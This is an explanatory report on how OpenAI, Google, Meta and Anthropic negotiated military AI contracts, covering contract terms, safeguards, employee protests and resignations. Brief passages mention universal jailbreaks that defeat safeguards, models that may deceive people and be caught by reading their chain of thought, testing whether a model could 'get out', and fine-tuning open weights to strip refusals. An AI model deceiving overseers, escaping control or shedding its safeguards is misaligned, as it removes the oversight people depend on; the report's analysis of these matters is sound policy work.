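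OpenAI can also run and update its safety stack without asking the Pentagon's permission, if its description of the agreement is accurate. Users might still get around it. Transformer cites researchers at the UK government's AI Security Institute who found "universal jailbreaks", techniques that defeat a model's safeguards across many kinds of request, for every system they tested. The legal difficulty is more serious, because OpenAI has promised the Pentagon all lawful uses but has also kept full discretion over what its safeguards block. Tillipman asks which term prevails when the safeguards block something lawful, and the published excerpts don't contain an answer.

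Altman's remarks to employees suggest that the answer will depend on OpenAI's bargaining power. He told them that they "do not get to make operational decisions", and hoped that OpenAI's models would be good enough for the government to work with the company "even if our safety stack annoys them". He expected at least one competitor, presumably xAI, to do whatever the Pentagon wanted. If he is right, OpenAI can keep its safety stack for as long as its models are clearly better than a more compliant supplier's.

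The third safeguard is staff. OpenAI promised that engineers with security clearances would help the government and that cleared researchers in safety and alignment (making models act as people intend) would be "in the loop". It needs the Pentagon's cooperation to do this, because the government grants clearances and controls access to classified work. OpenAI has not explained what the researchers see or whether they can stop anything. A few cleared employees could not follow everything that an organization with more than two million service members does with a model, so they would have to rely on logs and classifiers to find uses that need review.

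OpenAI says it could end the contract if the Pentagon broke the terms, but that would not undo the use it objected to. OpenAI also has fewer standard legal remedies than an ordinary contractor. In March, Tillipman could not tell what kind of contract OpenAI had signed, but the documents released in September show that the February deal amended the 2025 prototype agreement. The law that normally governs disputes between contractors and the government does not apply to such agreements, so OpenAI has only the procedures it negotiated for itself. It might also be unable to withdraw during a war. The Washington Post reported that if Anthropic told the military to stop using Claude, the administration would use government powers to keep it until a replacement was ready.

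### The "minimal refusal rates" document

Mulligan's assurance that the Pentagon was not asking OpenAI to change how its models behave became harder to accept in September 2026. The papers The Intercept obtained included an updated version of OpenAI's contract, labeled P00003, under which OpenAI would test and refine "OpenAI Mission Models" for national security problems. The contract defined these as models designed for national security that "have minimal refusal rates".

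OpenAI says that this was an early draft from the Pentagon, that it rejected the wording, and that the Pentagon agreed to take it out. The Pentagon says the phrase does not appear in any active contract with OpenAI. Several facts make the story less tidy:

- The Intercept had asked only for final, signed documents, and nothing it received bore a draft marking.
- In a separate paper dated February 6, 2026, both sides signed their agreement to an expanded version P00003.
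- A Justice Department lawyer representing the Pentagon first confirmed that the document was the signed contract. The lawyer withdrew this hours later, after The Intercept had contacted OpenAI, and said some days afterwards that it was not the final version.

These facts are compatible with OpenAI's account. Drafts and final versions of a contract amendment often carry the same number, so the version signed on February 6 may not have contained the phrase, and the officials who handle records requests may have released the wrong file. The Pentagon's denial covers only active contracts, so it would be true even if an earlier version that has since been replaced included the phrase. OpenAI's denial is broader, because the company says it "never agreed" to such language. Either party could settle the matter by releasing the signed version. The Justice Department lawyer promised the correct document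 but gave no date.

Khlaaf, the former OpenAI safety engineer, thinks the phrase probably means few safeguards or none. It could also mean a model that does not refuse ordinary military work. The consumer version of ChatGPT refused to help The Intercept prioritize targets for drone strikes, and any model for military planners would have to refuse fewer requests.

Even on OpenAI's account, the Pentagon at some point asked for models that seldom refuse. OpenAI's refusal to put this in writing would be the clearest known case of it rejecting a Pentagon demand about the models themselves. The refusal does not show who inside the company objected, or how often the models OpenAI delivered decline requests.

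### What employees did

OpenAI's employees began to object before the company had a deal with the Pentagon. Gizmodo's *OpenAI leadership defends deal with Pentagon as employees wait in limbo* reported that 96 had signed an open letter asking the company to keep refusing the Pentagon's demands on surveillance and autonomous killing. Many, including vice presidents and department heads, also signed a letter asking the Pentagon to withdraw its designation of Anthropic as a supply chain risk, a position OpenAI's leaders shared.

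Some employees criticized the agreement under their own names. The research scientist Aidan McLaughlin wrote that he did not think "this deal was worth it". Fortune's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman defends decision to strike Pentagon deal amid backlash* (2026) reported that Leo Gao, who works on alignment, accused the company of accepting "all lawful purposes" and then adding "window dressing" to suggest further limits. According to The Information, Altman and Mulligan tried to calm employees by explaining the deal in more detail, as did Barak, who works on safety.

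Caitlin Kalinowski, who led OpenAI's robotics hardware work, resigned on March 7. She wrote that surveillance of Americans without judicial oversight and lethal autonomy without human authorization "deserved more deliberation than they got". Daily Sabah's *OpenAI's hardware research leader quits after Pentagon deal* reported that she called the issue "a governance concern first and foremost", because the company had announced the deal before defining its guardrails. Kalinowski left after the amendment, so the new surveillance wording had evidently not satisfied her. She was not on the safety staff, and the coverage names no one else who resigned over the deal.

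OpenAI did change a term within three days of signing, but employees were only one source of pressure. Glover notes that ChatGPT uninstalls rose by nearly 300 percent after the announcement, while Claude became the most downloaded app in the United States. Tillipman attributes the amendment to the public backlash as a whole, including the employees' letters and the user boycott, rather than to any formal legal or governance review. Altman conceded in a message to staff that the company should not have rushed and that the deal had "looked opportunistic and sloppy".

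The protest led OpenAI to rewrite the surveillance clause, which customers and civil liberties groups had objected to along with its employees. OpenAI announced no change to the autonomous weapons clause or to "all lawful purposes", although the employees' letter had also objected to autonomous killing. The Pentagon could also accept the new surveillance wording while conceding little, since it had always said it did not want to spy on Americans. One of its officials told Axios that the change proved the dispute "was never about 'mass surveillance' in the first place".

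### Did safety staff gain influence?

On paper, a military agreement gives OpenAI's cleared safety researchers a role and leaves the company in control of its safety stack. OpenAI says it rejected a demand for models that rarely refuse. It also says it delayed classified work until its safeguards were ready, which would mean that safety work had delayed a sale.

The procurement argument, however, requires safety staff to gain influence from the buyer's demands, and here the safety measures seem to have come from the seller. OpenAI needed them to defend the deal to its employees and customers, while the Pentagon, according to Altman, might merely tolerate them. A safeguard that annoys the customer gives safety staff less leverage than a test the customer insists on. OpenAI has not reported giving these staff a larger budget or a veto over military uses. Gao learned enough about the agreement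 to criticize it, but could do so only after the company had signed.

The Pentagon does insist on some tests. In August 2026 it added ChatGPT Mil, a version of ChatGPT for unclassified work, to its internal AI portal after months of security testing. In June an OpenAI official had expected it to launch in early July. According to a former defense official cited in Nextgov's *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today* (2026), the Defense Information Systems Agency builds a secure environment for such launches, and the NSA then looks for ways that attackers could break in or the model could get out. AI safety researchers also worry about models getting out. But government agencies do this testing, and they mainly test the security of the system around the model.

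OpenAI's safety staff had more say in the general principles for national security work that the company published in July 2026. According to OpenAI's *Our approach to government and national security partnerships* (2026), the company held listening sessions across its workforce and consulted employees from research, safety, policy and government sales, with help from David Kris, an outside national security expert. This was the deliberation that Kalinowski had found lacking in February. The principles also apply to the existing Pentagon agreement.

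The principles are more detailed than the February red lines but more permissive in one respect. In February OpenAI ruled out any use of its technology to direct autonomous weapons. In the principles, OpenAI opposes systems that select and engage targets without "appropriate levels of human authorization", and adds that appropriate judgment does not require a human decision on every action. Work on targeting is "not categorically disallowed", though it calls for closer review. OpenAI still describes the February restriction as part of its contract and considers it consistent with the principles. The two are consistent only if the restriction has the narrow meaning of the contract clause rather than the broader one the public red line appeared to have.

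The principles also commit OpenAI to a "set process" for reviewing military uses, but they don't identify who runs it or who can reject a use. If safety staff hold that power, the agreement may yet increase their influence. So far the evidence shows that OpenAI consults them and uses their work to justify its military business, a weaker role than the procurement argument predicts.

The dependence argument fits the evidence somewhat better. Between June 2025 and February 2026, OpenAI went from requiring the Pentagon to follow its usage policy to accepting nearly any lawful use. The Pentagon was demanding this of all its suppliers at the time and had just excluded one that refused. But OpenAI had dropped its ban on military work two years earlier without any threat of exclusion, and it still speaks about contested uses. In July it said it supported legislation on domestic surveillance and autonomous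 weapons, which would let Congress impose limits that OpenAI had not obtained from the Pentagon by contract.

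## Google: from leaving Project Maven to classified Gemini

OpenAI's employees helped get one clause of a military contract rewritten, but Google's employees once achieved far more. In 2018 their protest led the company to give up a Pentagon project and promise not to build AI for weapons. In April 2026 they published a letter to try to stop a much larger agreement, and a day later news came out that Google had signed it.

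### Project Maven and the 2018 principles

Project Maven was a Pentagon program that used AI to analyze video from surveillance drones, partly to help find targets. Google was its AI partner. About 4,000 Google employees signed a petition against the work, according to The Next Web's *Google signed the Pentagon’s classified AI deal*, and several resigned. Management resisted at first, then decided not to renew the contract, which was worth a few million dollars. Palantir, which now supplies the Maven Smart System, took over the work.

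Google then published AI principles that ruled out weapons "whose principal purpose or implementation is to cause or directly facilitate injury to people" and surveillance "violating internationally accepted norms", as Turner (2026) recalls in *Why I Left Google DeepMind*. Alex Turner was a research scientist at Google DeepMind, the company's AI lab, until he left over the 2026 agreement. He credits the principles for Google's decision, also in 2018, to drop its bid for a $10 billion contract.

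The pledge still allowed much military work, because it covered only technology whose main purpose or use was to injure people. In December 2022, while the pledge was in force, Google won a share of a $9 billion Pentagon contract for cloud computing.

### Google drops the pledge

Google removed both exclusions on February 4, 2025. Demis Hassabis, then head of Google DeepMind, co-wrote the announcement. Google cited "a global competition taking place for AI leadership", and Hassabis argued that the company needed to work with governments so that democratic values would prevail. In the new principles, Google promises human oversight and respect for international law and human rights. Turner understands Google to have replaced its list of forbidden uses with a test of whether a project's benefits substantially outweigh its harms.

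Turner objects that a company can always persuade itself that the benefits outweigh the harms, which is what principles exist to prevent. He also points out that Google can weigh only the harms of uses it knows about. Hassabis nevertheless told staff that the principles had not changed.

Google's military business grew quickly afterwards. In December 2025 the Pentagon launched GenAI.mil, its AI portal for unclassified work, with Google's Gemini as the chatbot. In March 2026 Google added AI agents for the Pentagon's workforce of three million.

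### The classified agreement of April 2026

On April 28, 2026, The Information reported that Google had agreed to let the Pentagon use Gemini on classified networks for "any lawful government purpose". The agreement amended Google's $200 million contract from July 2025, according to eWeek's *Google’s New Pentagon AI Deal Sparks Concern Over ‘Irreparable Damage’* (2026). Google and the Pentagon's AI chief, Cameron Stanley, both confirmed the arrangement, but neither has published the terms. The Information relied on a single anonymous source for the quoted wording, as The Next Web pointed out in *Google signs classified AI deal with the Pentagon*. A source also confirmed "all lawful use" to Axios, which reported it in *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal*.

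In the reported text, the two sides agree that Gemini is not meant for domestic mass surveillance or autonomous weapons, and that it "should not be used" for them "without appropriate human oversight and control". This is much weaker than a prohibition, because "should not" expresses an expectation and the reported text doesn't define appropriate oversight. The oversight condition could also apply to surveillance as well as to weapons, in which case the Pentagon could carry out mass surveillance of Americans as long as suitable officials supervised it.

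According to The Information, Google also has no right to "control or veto lawful government operational decision-making", and it must help adjust its safety settings and filters when the government asks. Charlie Bullock, a lawyer at the research group LawAI, took this to mean that Google would have to remove any safeguard that blocked a lawful use (Nolan 2026, *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts*). OpenAI, by contrast, says it keeps full discretion over its safeguards. Google's agreement counts against the procurement argument because, although it gives the people who maintain its safeguards work to do for a military customer, that work may be to loosen them.

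Google says publicly that it remains committed to a "private and public sector consensus" against using AI for domestic mass surveillance or autonomous weaponry without appropriate human oversight. This statement has the same ambiguity as the contract and does not commit Google to enforcing anything.

Enforcement would be difficult in any case. Google provides Gemini through an API, which lets a customer's software send requests to the model, and a provider can normally scan those requests for misuse. But classified networks have no connection to the public internet, and Turner guesses that Google installs servers in a military data center and that these servers send nothing back to Google. If he is right, Google sees no more of the military's requests than Anthropic saw with Claude Gov.

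Turner thinks this is dangerous even if the military behaves well. One of the best ways to catch a model deceiving people is to read its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out as it works. He expects any credible argument for the safety of Google's advanced models to rely heavily on this monitoring. Inside a classified data center, only government staff could do it, and he doubts they will have the training unless the military makes a deliberate effort.

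### The employees' letter

The letter to Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, appeared on April 27 with about 580 signatures and soon had more than 600. A week later, a DeepMind researcher told Nolan that it had about a thousand, only a quarter of the 2018 total. The signers came from Google's AI and cloud divisions and included more than 20 directors, senior directors and vice presidents. A third of the signers withheld their names for fear of retaliation.

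They asked Pichai to refuse all classified work, arguing that Google could not monitor how the military used its models in such work. Their request went further than Anthropic's red lines, which rule out only particular uses. Turner signed the letter even though he disagreed with where it set the limit.

Google did not negotiate, and told staff in a memo that it "proudly" worked with the US military and would continue to. The DeepMind researcher described an internal memo on responsible AI and military partnerships that did not mention the agreement. Google never announced the deal internally, and some employees had not heard of it or of the letter. According to IBTimes UK's *'Incredibly Ashamed'*, Sofia Liguori, a research engineer at DeepMind, told Bloomberg that the company had responded by encouraging staff to trust its leaders.

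By then Turner had spent two months trying to influence those leaders in private. About 250 colleagues signed his petition to Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, who had pledged in 2018 never to support lethal autonomous weapons. Dean signed a court brief supporting Anthropic. Turner also wrote a 25-page proposal for a review body under the chief scientist. The body could have delayed a contract by at most ten days, and management could have overruled it, but Google would have had to disclose each override to its AI staff once a year. Hassabis referred the proposal to two senior policy employees, and Turner never received an assessment from them.

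This account comes from one participant, Turner, who does not know everything that Dean or Hassabis did privately. But the proposal would have required little of Google, and several experts in military and surveillance law had praised it. If Google's leaders had wanted to give safety-minded staff a formal role in military contracts, adopting it would have been an easy way to do so.

### The drone swarm contest

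Two months before the agreement, Google had withdrawn from a project more obviously connected to weapons, a $100 million Pentagon prize contest for technology to let commanders direct swarms of autonomous drones by voice. Google had advanced in the contest, but told the government on February 11, 2026, that it was pulling out. It cited a lack of "resourcing", but Bloomberg reviewed records indicating that the decision followed an internal ethics review, according to The Next Web.

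The withdrawal suggests that Google's reviewers can still stop a project, although the company may also have been short of staff. But Google lost little by withdrawing. It gave up only the chance of a prize, and by citing a lack of resources it avoided a public argument with the Pentagon over principle.

The reviewers also had a specific product to judge, a voice-control system for drone swarms, and its purpose was obvious. Gemini's purpose depends on who is using it. Under the April agreement, the military could try to use Gemini for much the same task on a classified network, and Google might never find out. Reviewing projects one at a time therefore offers little protection once the company has sold general access.

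### Why the 2018 protest worked and the 2026 protest did not

A DeepMind researcher interviewed for Nolan's *UK-based Google DeepMind workers vote to unionize over military AI contracts* (2026) said that employees had never had much direct leverage, but they could make a controversial project more trouble than it was worth to the company. Maven was an easy target because it brought in little money and management could end it by letting the contract run out.

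Many current and former employees blame the labor market for their loss of influence, because layoffs have made threatening to resign riskier for them and less worrying to management. This is plausible for Google as a whole, where 4,500 employees signed a petition for layoff protections in July 2026 (ABC7 San Francisco, *4,500 Google employees sign petition demanding layoff protections*, 2026). More employees signed it than signed against Maven, so Google's workers can still organize in large numbers, but they now do so to protect their jobs. The explanation is less convincing for DeepMind, which has had no layoffs in years and whose researchers are hard to replace (Steinhorn, *DeepMind Employees Have Leverage*, 2026).

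Google had also made protest harder to organize. A former employee who resigned over Maven told Nolan that the company afterwards shut down many internal mailing lists and its internal social network. Secrecy about the 2026 negotiations probably also reduced the number of signatures. But a larger petition might not have changed the result, because Google had more reasons to sign a deal than in 2018.

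Other suppliers were available both in 2018, when Palantir was ready to take over Maven, and in 2026, when OpenAI and xAI were ready to serve classified networks. Turner concedes that the Pentagon would have rejected his proposed limits and that xAI would have supplied its models anyway. But the rivals in 2026 did change how a refusal would look. By May 1, when the Pentagon named Google among eight companies with agreements for classified networks, Anthropic was the conspicuous exception.

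Anthropic's treatment also showed the possible consequences of refusing, and Google's employees had faced no comparable threat in 2018. In March, Turner warned colleagues that Google was likely to give in because it had many government contracts and was exposed to antitrust action by the Justice Department. Senior managers assured him that the company would not sign.

Political risk cannot fully explain Google's move into military work, because Google dropped its weapons pledge a year before the Pentagon threatened Anthropic. By February 2026, Gemini was already part of the Pentagon's everyday software. Most likely, Google had decided to pursue military business for commercial reasons, and the threat to Anthropic then made it much harder for Google to refuse classified work.

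Fear of the government also doesn't explain why Google reportedly accepted weaker terms than OpenAI, which faced the same government. Google's reputation may be part of the reason. In March 2026 the New York Times reported, in a passage Turner quotes, that some Pentagon officials were reluctant to rely on Google because it had left Maven. The Google researchers who supported Anthropic in court added to these doubts. Google therefore had a greater need to show it wouldn't back out again, so the employees' victory in 2018 may have made the company less willing to bargain in 2026.

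Google has an enormous civilian business, so by the dependence argument it should have held out for a long time. But it signed only two months after OpenAI, and the Pentagon's own hesitation may account for some of that delay. The money from the contract is therefore a poor explanation for Google's decision to sign. The threat of exclusion and the company's ambition to sell more to the government explain it better.

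### Resignations and the union at DeepMind

At least four people, including Turner, have left Google or announced their departure over its military work. René Mayrhofer, a director who worked on Android security, gave notice in June, and Collins (2026) used his verdict as its headline, *'Google Management Has Lost Its Moral Compass'*. Andreas Kirsch, an AI researcher at DeepMind, resigned in October. According to Wang (2026), in *我为自己的工作感到羞耻*, he told the BBC that Google's oversight was too weak for it to deploy AI responsibly in classified settings or to develop superintelligence safely. Google replied that it reviews public-sector contracts through a consistent process and protects employees who raise concerns.

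Liguori, who had worked on making electrical grids more efficient, stopped working the day after news of the agreement and formally resigned in October. *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract* (Biddle, 2026) describes her objections to both the Pentagon deal and Google's contracts with Israel. She spoke publicly despite a lifelong ban on disparaging the company. *The Google Whistleblower Taking on Big Tech Over Its Role in Gaza* (Breese, 2026) reports that in early November a Google executive told UK staff the company would not enforce the ban against people who criticize it after leaving. Former employees can now speak more freely about Google's military contracts, which have not changed.

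Dean, whose departure Turner had thought most likely to sway Google, left in August. Hassabis stepped down as chief executive at the same time and became chairman. Nolan (2026), in *How stalled models, missed deadlines, and staff burnout led to the unraveling*, linked the upheaval to DeepMind's product and workforce troubles. Turner acknowledges that no public evidence connects Dean's exit with the Pentagon. Even if Dean left because of the agreement, Google had already signed it, so a threat to resign could no longer prevent it.

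DeepMind's staff in London are trying to form a union. In a May 2026 ballot open only to Communication Workers Union members at the lab, 98 percent of those who voted supported seeking recognition. The organizers want Google to restore its old pledge, create an independent ethics body and let individuals refuse projects on moral grounds. Google declined to recognize the union voluntarily but agreed to talks through a state-backed conciliation service, according to Reuters' *Google rejects UK union recognition but offers talks via conciliation body* (2026).

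The talks did not lead to union recognition. According to Bot Mutiny's *Google DeepMind Staff Seek UK Union Ballot* (2026), the Communication Workers Union and Unite applied on November 12 to the UK's Central Arbitration Committee, which can order a ballot. The ballot had not taken place by December 1. If the unions win, Google will have to bargain with them, and they will represent 1,000 to 1,200 people.

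Even if employees win the union ballot, Google may not have to bargain with them over its Pentagon work. According to Steinhorn, the company argues that the law limits negotiations to matters such as hours and holiday pay. If that is correct, employees would have no formal say over military contracts and would have to rely on their value to the company, as they did in 2018. Liguori, who took part in the union drive before she resigned, thinks Google could not withstand a strike by the people who maintain Gemini, though she does not expect one soon.

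## Meta: an open model offered to the armed forces

Google's employees wanted the company to refuse classified work because it could not see what the military did with Gemini. Meta likewise cannot see what anyone does with the Llama models they download. It publishes their weights, the numbers a model learns in training and uses to produce its answers, so anyone can run Llama on their own computers without Meta knowing. Even so, Meta's license prohibited military use until November 2024.

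### The exemption from the license

Meta's acceptable use policy ruled out projects related to "military, warfare, nuclear industries or applications" and espionage, according to NDTV. On November 4, 2024, Meta made an exception for US defense and national security agencies and their contractors. It made the same exception for their counterparts in Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, the United States' closest intelligence partners, but kept the prohibition for everyone else.

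In *Open Source AI Can Help America Lead in AI*, Nick Clegg (2024), then Meta's president of global affairs, named 14 companies that would bring Llama to government agencies. Six of the companies sell cloud or data services: Amazon Web Services, Microsoft, Oracle, IBM, Databricks and Snowflake. Lockheed Martin, Leidos, Booz Allen, Accenture Federal Services and Deloitte are established contractors and consultancies, and Palantir, Anduril and Scale AI are newer technology firms with military customers.

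Some of their projects were far from combat. Oracle was using Llama to combine aircraft maintenance documents so that technicians could find faults faster, and Lockheed Martin was using it to write code and analyze data. Scale AI was adapting Llama for tasks closer to combat, such as planning operations and identifying adversaries' vulnerabilities.

Clegg's post did not mention the ban that Meta was relaxing or name any use that US agencies had to avoid. It made countries responsible for using AI ethically and in line with international law. Anthropic and OpenAI later argued with the Pentagon over who should interpret the limits on their models, but Meta had largely left that decision to the government more than a year earlier, without any known pressure to do so.

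Clegg's main justification was competition with China. He expected the world to settle on one standard for open AI models, much as it had adopted Linux and Android, and thought the standard should be American. The argument was also commercial, because Llama was the best-known American candidate and every agency that adopted it would strengthen its position.

### Chinese military researchers and Llama

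Three days before the announcement, Reuters' *Chinese researchers develop AI model for military use* (2024) reported that institutions linked to China's People's Liberation Army were building on Llama. Their tool, ChatBIT, used a version with 13 billion parameters, which was small even then. The researchers fine-tuned the model, or trained it further, on 100,000 military conversations, according to The Decoder's *Chinese military adapts Meta's AI model despite licensing restrictions*. They did not specify in their paper what the chatbot was for.

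Meta replied that military use violated its terms, but it had no practical way to enforce them. RSIS (2025), a school of international studies in Singapore, sees this problem with any open model, since users can modify it for new purposes after its release.

Meta had probably prepared its announcement before the report came out, and the report made it more awkward. The timing makes the exemption look like a response to the news, but Meta could hardly have lined up 14 partners in three days, and some of them were already building on Llama.

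ChatBIT does support the case for the exemption. A license restrains people who worry about breaking it, such as Lockheed Martin's lawyers, and Chinese military researchers had little reason to worry. Meta's ban therefore probably hindered American contractors more than the Chinese military. The exemption removed that disadvantage but did nothing to prevent Chinese use. To do that, Meta would have had to stop publishing its models, and even then it could not have recalled the copies already in China.

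### Headsets for soldiers

In May 2025, Meta went from permitting military use to working on military equipment. Meta and Anduril, an autonomous weapons maker that also works with OpenAI, agreed to design headsets for American soldiers. Anduril's founder, Palmer Luckey, had sold his earlier headset company, Oculus, to Meta.

Fortune (2025) described the first project, EagleEye, as helmets and headsets with sensors that help soldiers detect enemies and built-in computers for controlling drones. The devices connect to Lattice, Anduril's command software, which combines data from thousands of sources. The partnership therefore brings Meta's technology closer to the control of weapons than its use in an office chatbot would. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said the company was "proud" to help bring such technology to service members.

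Anduril and Meta paid for the early work themselves, according to the press release reprinted in ASDNews' *Anduril and Meta Team Up to Transform XR for the American Military* (2025). Later in 2025, the Army awarded Anduril $159 million to develop a prototype that combines night vision with digital displays, as Soldier Systems' *Anduril Awarded Contract to Redefine the Future of Mixed Reality* reports. Anduril leads the project and Meta is its technology partner. A competitor, Rivet Industries, has a $195 million contract, according to The Decoder's *Anduril will lead the Army’s mixed-reality headset project*.

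Meta's share of the $159 million is not public, but even the whole amount would be about 0.1% of Meta's 2024 revenue of $164.5 billion. Meta also has an indirect interest through its investment in Scale AI. Scale's Pentagon contract grew from $100 million to $500 million in May 2026, according to Bloomberg's *Meta-Backed Scale AI Wins $500 Million Defense Department Deal* (2026). The full contract would equal about 0.3% of Meta's 2024 revenue, and most of the money presumably pays for Scale's own work.

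Future sales could be much larger, since the prototype could lead to a production contract and the Army program aims to equip every soldier. The Pentagon spent $156 billion on contracts in the first seven months of fiscal 2025, according to Fortune, nearly as much as Meta's total revenue in 2024.

Meta also wanted government agencies to use its free model. In late 2024 it advertised for a "director of public sector enablement" to build a team that would promote its AI to federal, state and local agencies, The Information reported. It also advertised jobs helping agencies and contractors use Llama. Meta evidently expected some return on this hiring, though it may come as influence over technical standards or goodwill in Washington rather than as payment.

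### What Meta gives up by publishing the weights

A closed model on a classified network can resemble an open one, as Claude Gov did, but Anthropic still controlled the model's training and whether the military got a new version. Meta gives up most of that control too.

| | OpenAI's cloud models | Claude Gov | Downloaded Llama |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can the supplier see what users ask? | Yes, by OpenAI's account | No | No |
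| Can it change or switch off a model in use? | Yes, by OpenAI's account | No | No |
| Who decides what the model refuses? | OpenAI | Anthropic | Meta at first, then anyone who retrains the model |
| Can the supplier keep its next model from the military? | Yes | Yes | Only through the license, or by not publishing it |

Fine-tuning makes the biggest difference. Meta can train Llama to refuse to help with an attack, but anyone who has the weights can train it to comply. Scale AI did not need Meta's engineers to adapt the model for military planning, and the Chinese researchers did not need its consent. Whoever runs the model also controls any monitoring software around it, so Meta runs no safeguards that the Pentagon could ask it to loosen.

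Meta's safety staff therefore have to do their work before release. They can leave dangerous material out of the training data, teach the model to refuse some requests, test it, and argue against publishing it. Leaving material out probably protects better than teaching refusals, because a user who wants the missing knowledge has to find the data and train the model on it. If the staff discover a danger after the weights are public, they cannot withdraw the model and can only improve the next one.

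Open weights also have a safety advantage. The government can run its own tests on Llama, as Shanahan wanted for operational models, without Meta's permission. Universities and critics of military AI can test it too, so they don't have to trust a supplier's forecast of its own risks. But outsiders can examine only the version Meta published, not the changes a contractor makes when adapting Llama for secret work.

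The procurement argument barely applies to this arrangement. A military buyer that wants proof of reliability would ask the contractor who adapted Llama, since Meta does not know what the final system looks like. Testers at Scale AI or Lockheed Martin would therefore gain any new influence. Meta does supply part of the headset itself, but the Army's demands reach Meta through Anduril and probably concern hardware more than the behavior of a general-purpose model.

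### Muse and the classified networks

Meta's most capable models now belong to a newer family called Muse. Meta's *Introducing Muse Wonder and Muse Wonder Full* (2026) presents the latest two, released in October, as models for multi-step personal and professional tasks. The 2024 announcement covered only Llama, and Meta is not known to have offered Muse to the military or set terms for its military use.

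Meta was also absent from the list of suppliers for classified networks that the Pentagon named in May 2026. The War Department announcement listed SpaceX (which had taken over xAI), OpenAI, Google, Nvidia, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle. Their agreements allow "lawful operational use". In August, xAI's Grok and ChatGPT also joined the Pentagon's unclassified portal (Vincent, 2026, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*).

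Meta is absent from the May list, perhaps because it didn't want an agreement or because the Pentagon didn't want its models. An objection to open models is unlikely to be the reason, because the list includes Nvidia, which publishes models of its own, and Reflection, which set out to build open ones. Llama could be on classified networks anyway. Amazon, Microsoft and Oracle were all Meta's partners in 2024, and any of them could host it without a separate agreement between Meta and the Pentagon.

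If Meta offered Muse to the military as a service on its own servers, it could monitor use and update its safeguards. But it would then have to negotiate over those controls, and the Pentagon would probably ask it to accept all lawful uses. If Meta published the weights instead, it would avoid that negotiation but lose the controls.

### What Meta suggests about dependence

Meta's record is evidence against the idea that military revenue makes AI companies hostile to safety regulation, which implies that Meta should be among the least hostile. Meta opposed California's main AI safety bill in mid-2024, months before it lifted its ban on military use, and has since funded political committees that fight strict state AI laws. Military income cannot have caused opposition that came first, and Meta's later income from the headset project is too small to be a likely reason for continuing it.

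The threat of exclusion, which matters more to Anthropic than revenue does, is also weaker against Meta. If the Pentagon told contractors to stop using Llama, they would give up a model they had downloaded for free. Meta would lose the headset work and some prestige, but very few of its advertisers would have to leave. A ban that reached its suppliers could still hurt the company.

Meta had other reasons to oppose regulation. A law that makes developers report incidents or answer for misuse is harder to comply with when they can't see how people use their models or stop others from modifying them. The Federal Trade Commission was also suing to break Meta up when the company announced the exemption. Even without a military contract, a wish for goodwill in Washington could have encouraged Meta to make the exemption and be less outspoken about the government, though no public evidence establishes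 that it did.

Meta therefore gives good reason to doubt that military business explains a similar stance at OpenAI or Google. It is a poor test of whether such business can silence a company that supports regulation, because Meta had little support to withdraw. Anthropic is a better test, since it asked for safety laws while selling to the military.

Meta's silence about contested military uses is also hard to interpret. OpenAI and Anthropic had to take a position on surveillance and autonomous weapons because the Pentagon asked them to change their terms. The Pentagon had nothing left to ask for with Llama, since the military already had the weights and an exemption from the ban. Meta may be quiet because it wants more defense work, or because nobody has forced it to take a position.

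In June 2026 the US government was reportedly urging Meta to share its models for review because of security and safety concerns (Moon, 2026, *US government reportedly urging Meta to share its AI models*). The government could have made such a review a condition of purchase for a supplier that needed military sales. Because Meta doesn't depend on the Pentagon, the Pentagon has little power to pressure it into giving up safety limits or to demand safety tests.

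## Anthropic: the refusal of February 2026 and the blacklisting

By the time the Pentagon began to demand "any lawful use" from its AI suppliers, Meta had no limits left on military use. Anthropic still had two, and the military relied on Claude for much of its classified AI work. Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon is the clearest test so far of what happens when a supplier refuses to drop such a limit.

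### The limits Anthropic had already loosened

US defense and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. Anthropic's general usage policy ruled out much of their work, so in June the company wrote exceptions for selected agencies. *Expanding access to Claude for government* explained that these agencies could use Claude for legally authorized analysis of foreign intelligence, such as exposing covert influence campaigns or giving early warning of military action. They still could not use it for disinformation, censorship, or the design or use of weapons.

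By January 2026, Anthropic's policy for Pentagon work had become much looser. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found in August 2026 that the policy permitted offensive cyber operations and some kinds of intelligence collection. But the policy had always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

Anthropic also changed the model itself. Claude Gov reached the Pentagon through partners in March 2025, and Anthropic announced it that June. Anthropic's *Claude Gov models for U.S. national security customers* advertised that these models "refuse less" when they handle classified information, and said they had passed the same safety testing as the company's other models. Anthropic was therefore willing to reduce refusals for a military customer, at least where they got in the way of ordinary intelligence work.

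The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency vetted Anthropic for 18 months before granting it a Top Secret facility clearance, which allows a firm to support classified projects. In June 2025, Claude received the highest levels of cloud security approval for unclassified data. The usage limits were in place throughout, and the Pentagon recorded no concern about Anthropic as a supply chain risk before March 2026.

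### The talks over GenAI.mil

The dispute began in the fall of 2025, when Anthropic and the Pentagon discussed putting Claude on the Pentagon's GenAI.mil portal. The Pentagon told Anthropic to remove all its usage restrictions and allow the military and its contractors "all lawful uses" of Claude. In January 2026 Hegseth ordered officials to put a clause to this effect in every Pentagon contract for AI services.

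Anthropic refused to drop two of its restrictions but agreed to drop the rest, which was a large concession. In 2024 it had kept a broad ban on designing or using weapons. With only the two restrictions left, that ban would have shrunk to a ban on weapons that kill without human control.

From December 4 to March 4, Amodei discussed the remaining limits by email with Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering. They exchanged draft contract language, and the court described the private talks as respectful throughout. Amodei wrote that the limits came from Anthropic's knowledge of how its models behave and fail, and that the company was not second-guessing the military's expertise in running operations.

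Amodei gave different reasons for the two limits. On weapons, he argued that Claude was not reliable enough to select and attack targets without a human, given how grave a mistake could be. He did not object to such weapons in principle. In his public refusal, he called partly autonomous weapons vital to the defense of democracy and accepted that fully autonomous ones might prove critical too. He had offered to work with the Pentagon to make the systems more reliable, but it had not accepted the offer.

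His objection to mass surveillance was also partly technical, because Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended. But he was mainly concerned that the law had fallen behind the technology, because agencies may legally buy personal data that a capable model can assemble into a detailed picture of anyone's life. Better models would therefore strengthen the case for this limit, even as they weakened the case for the one on weapons.

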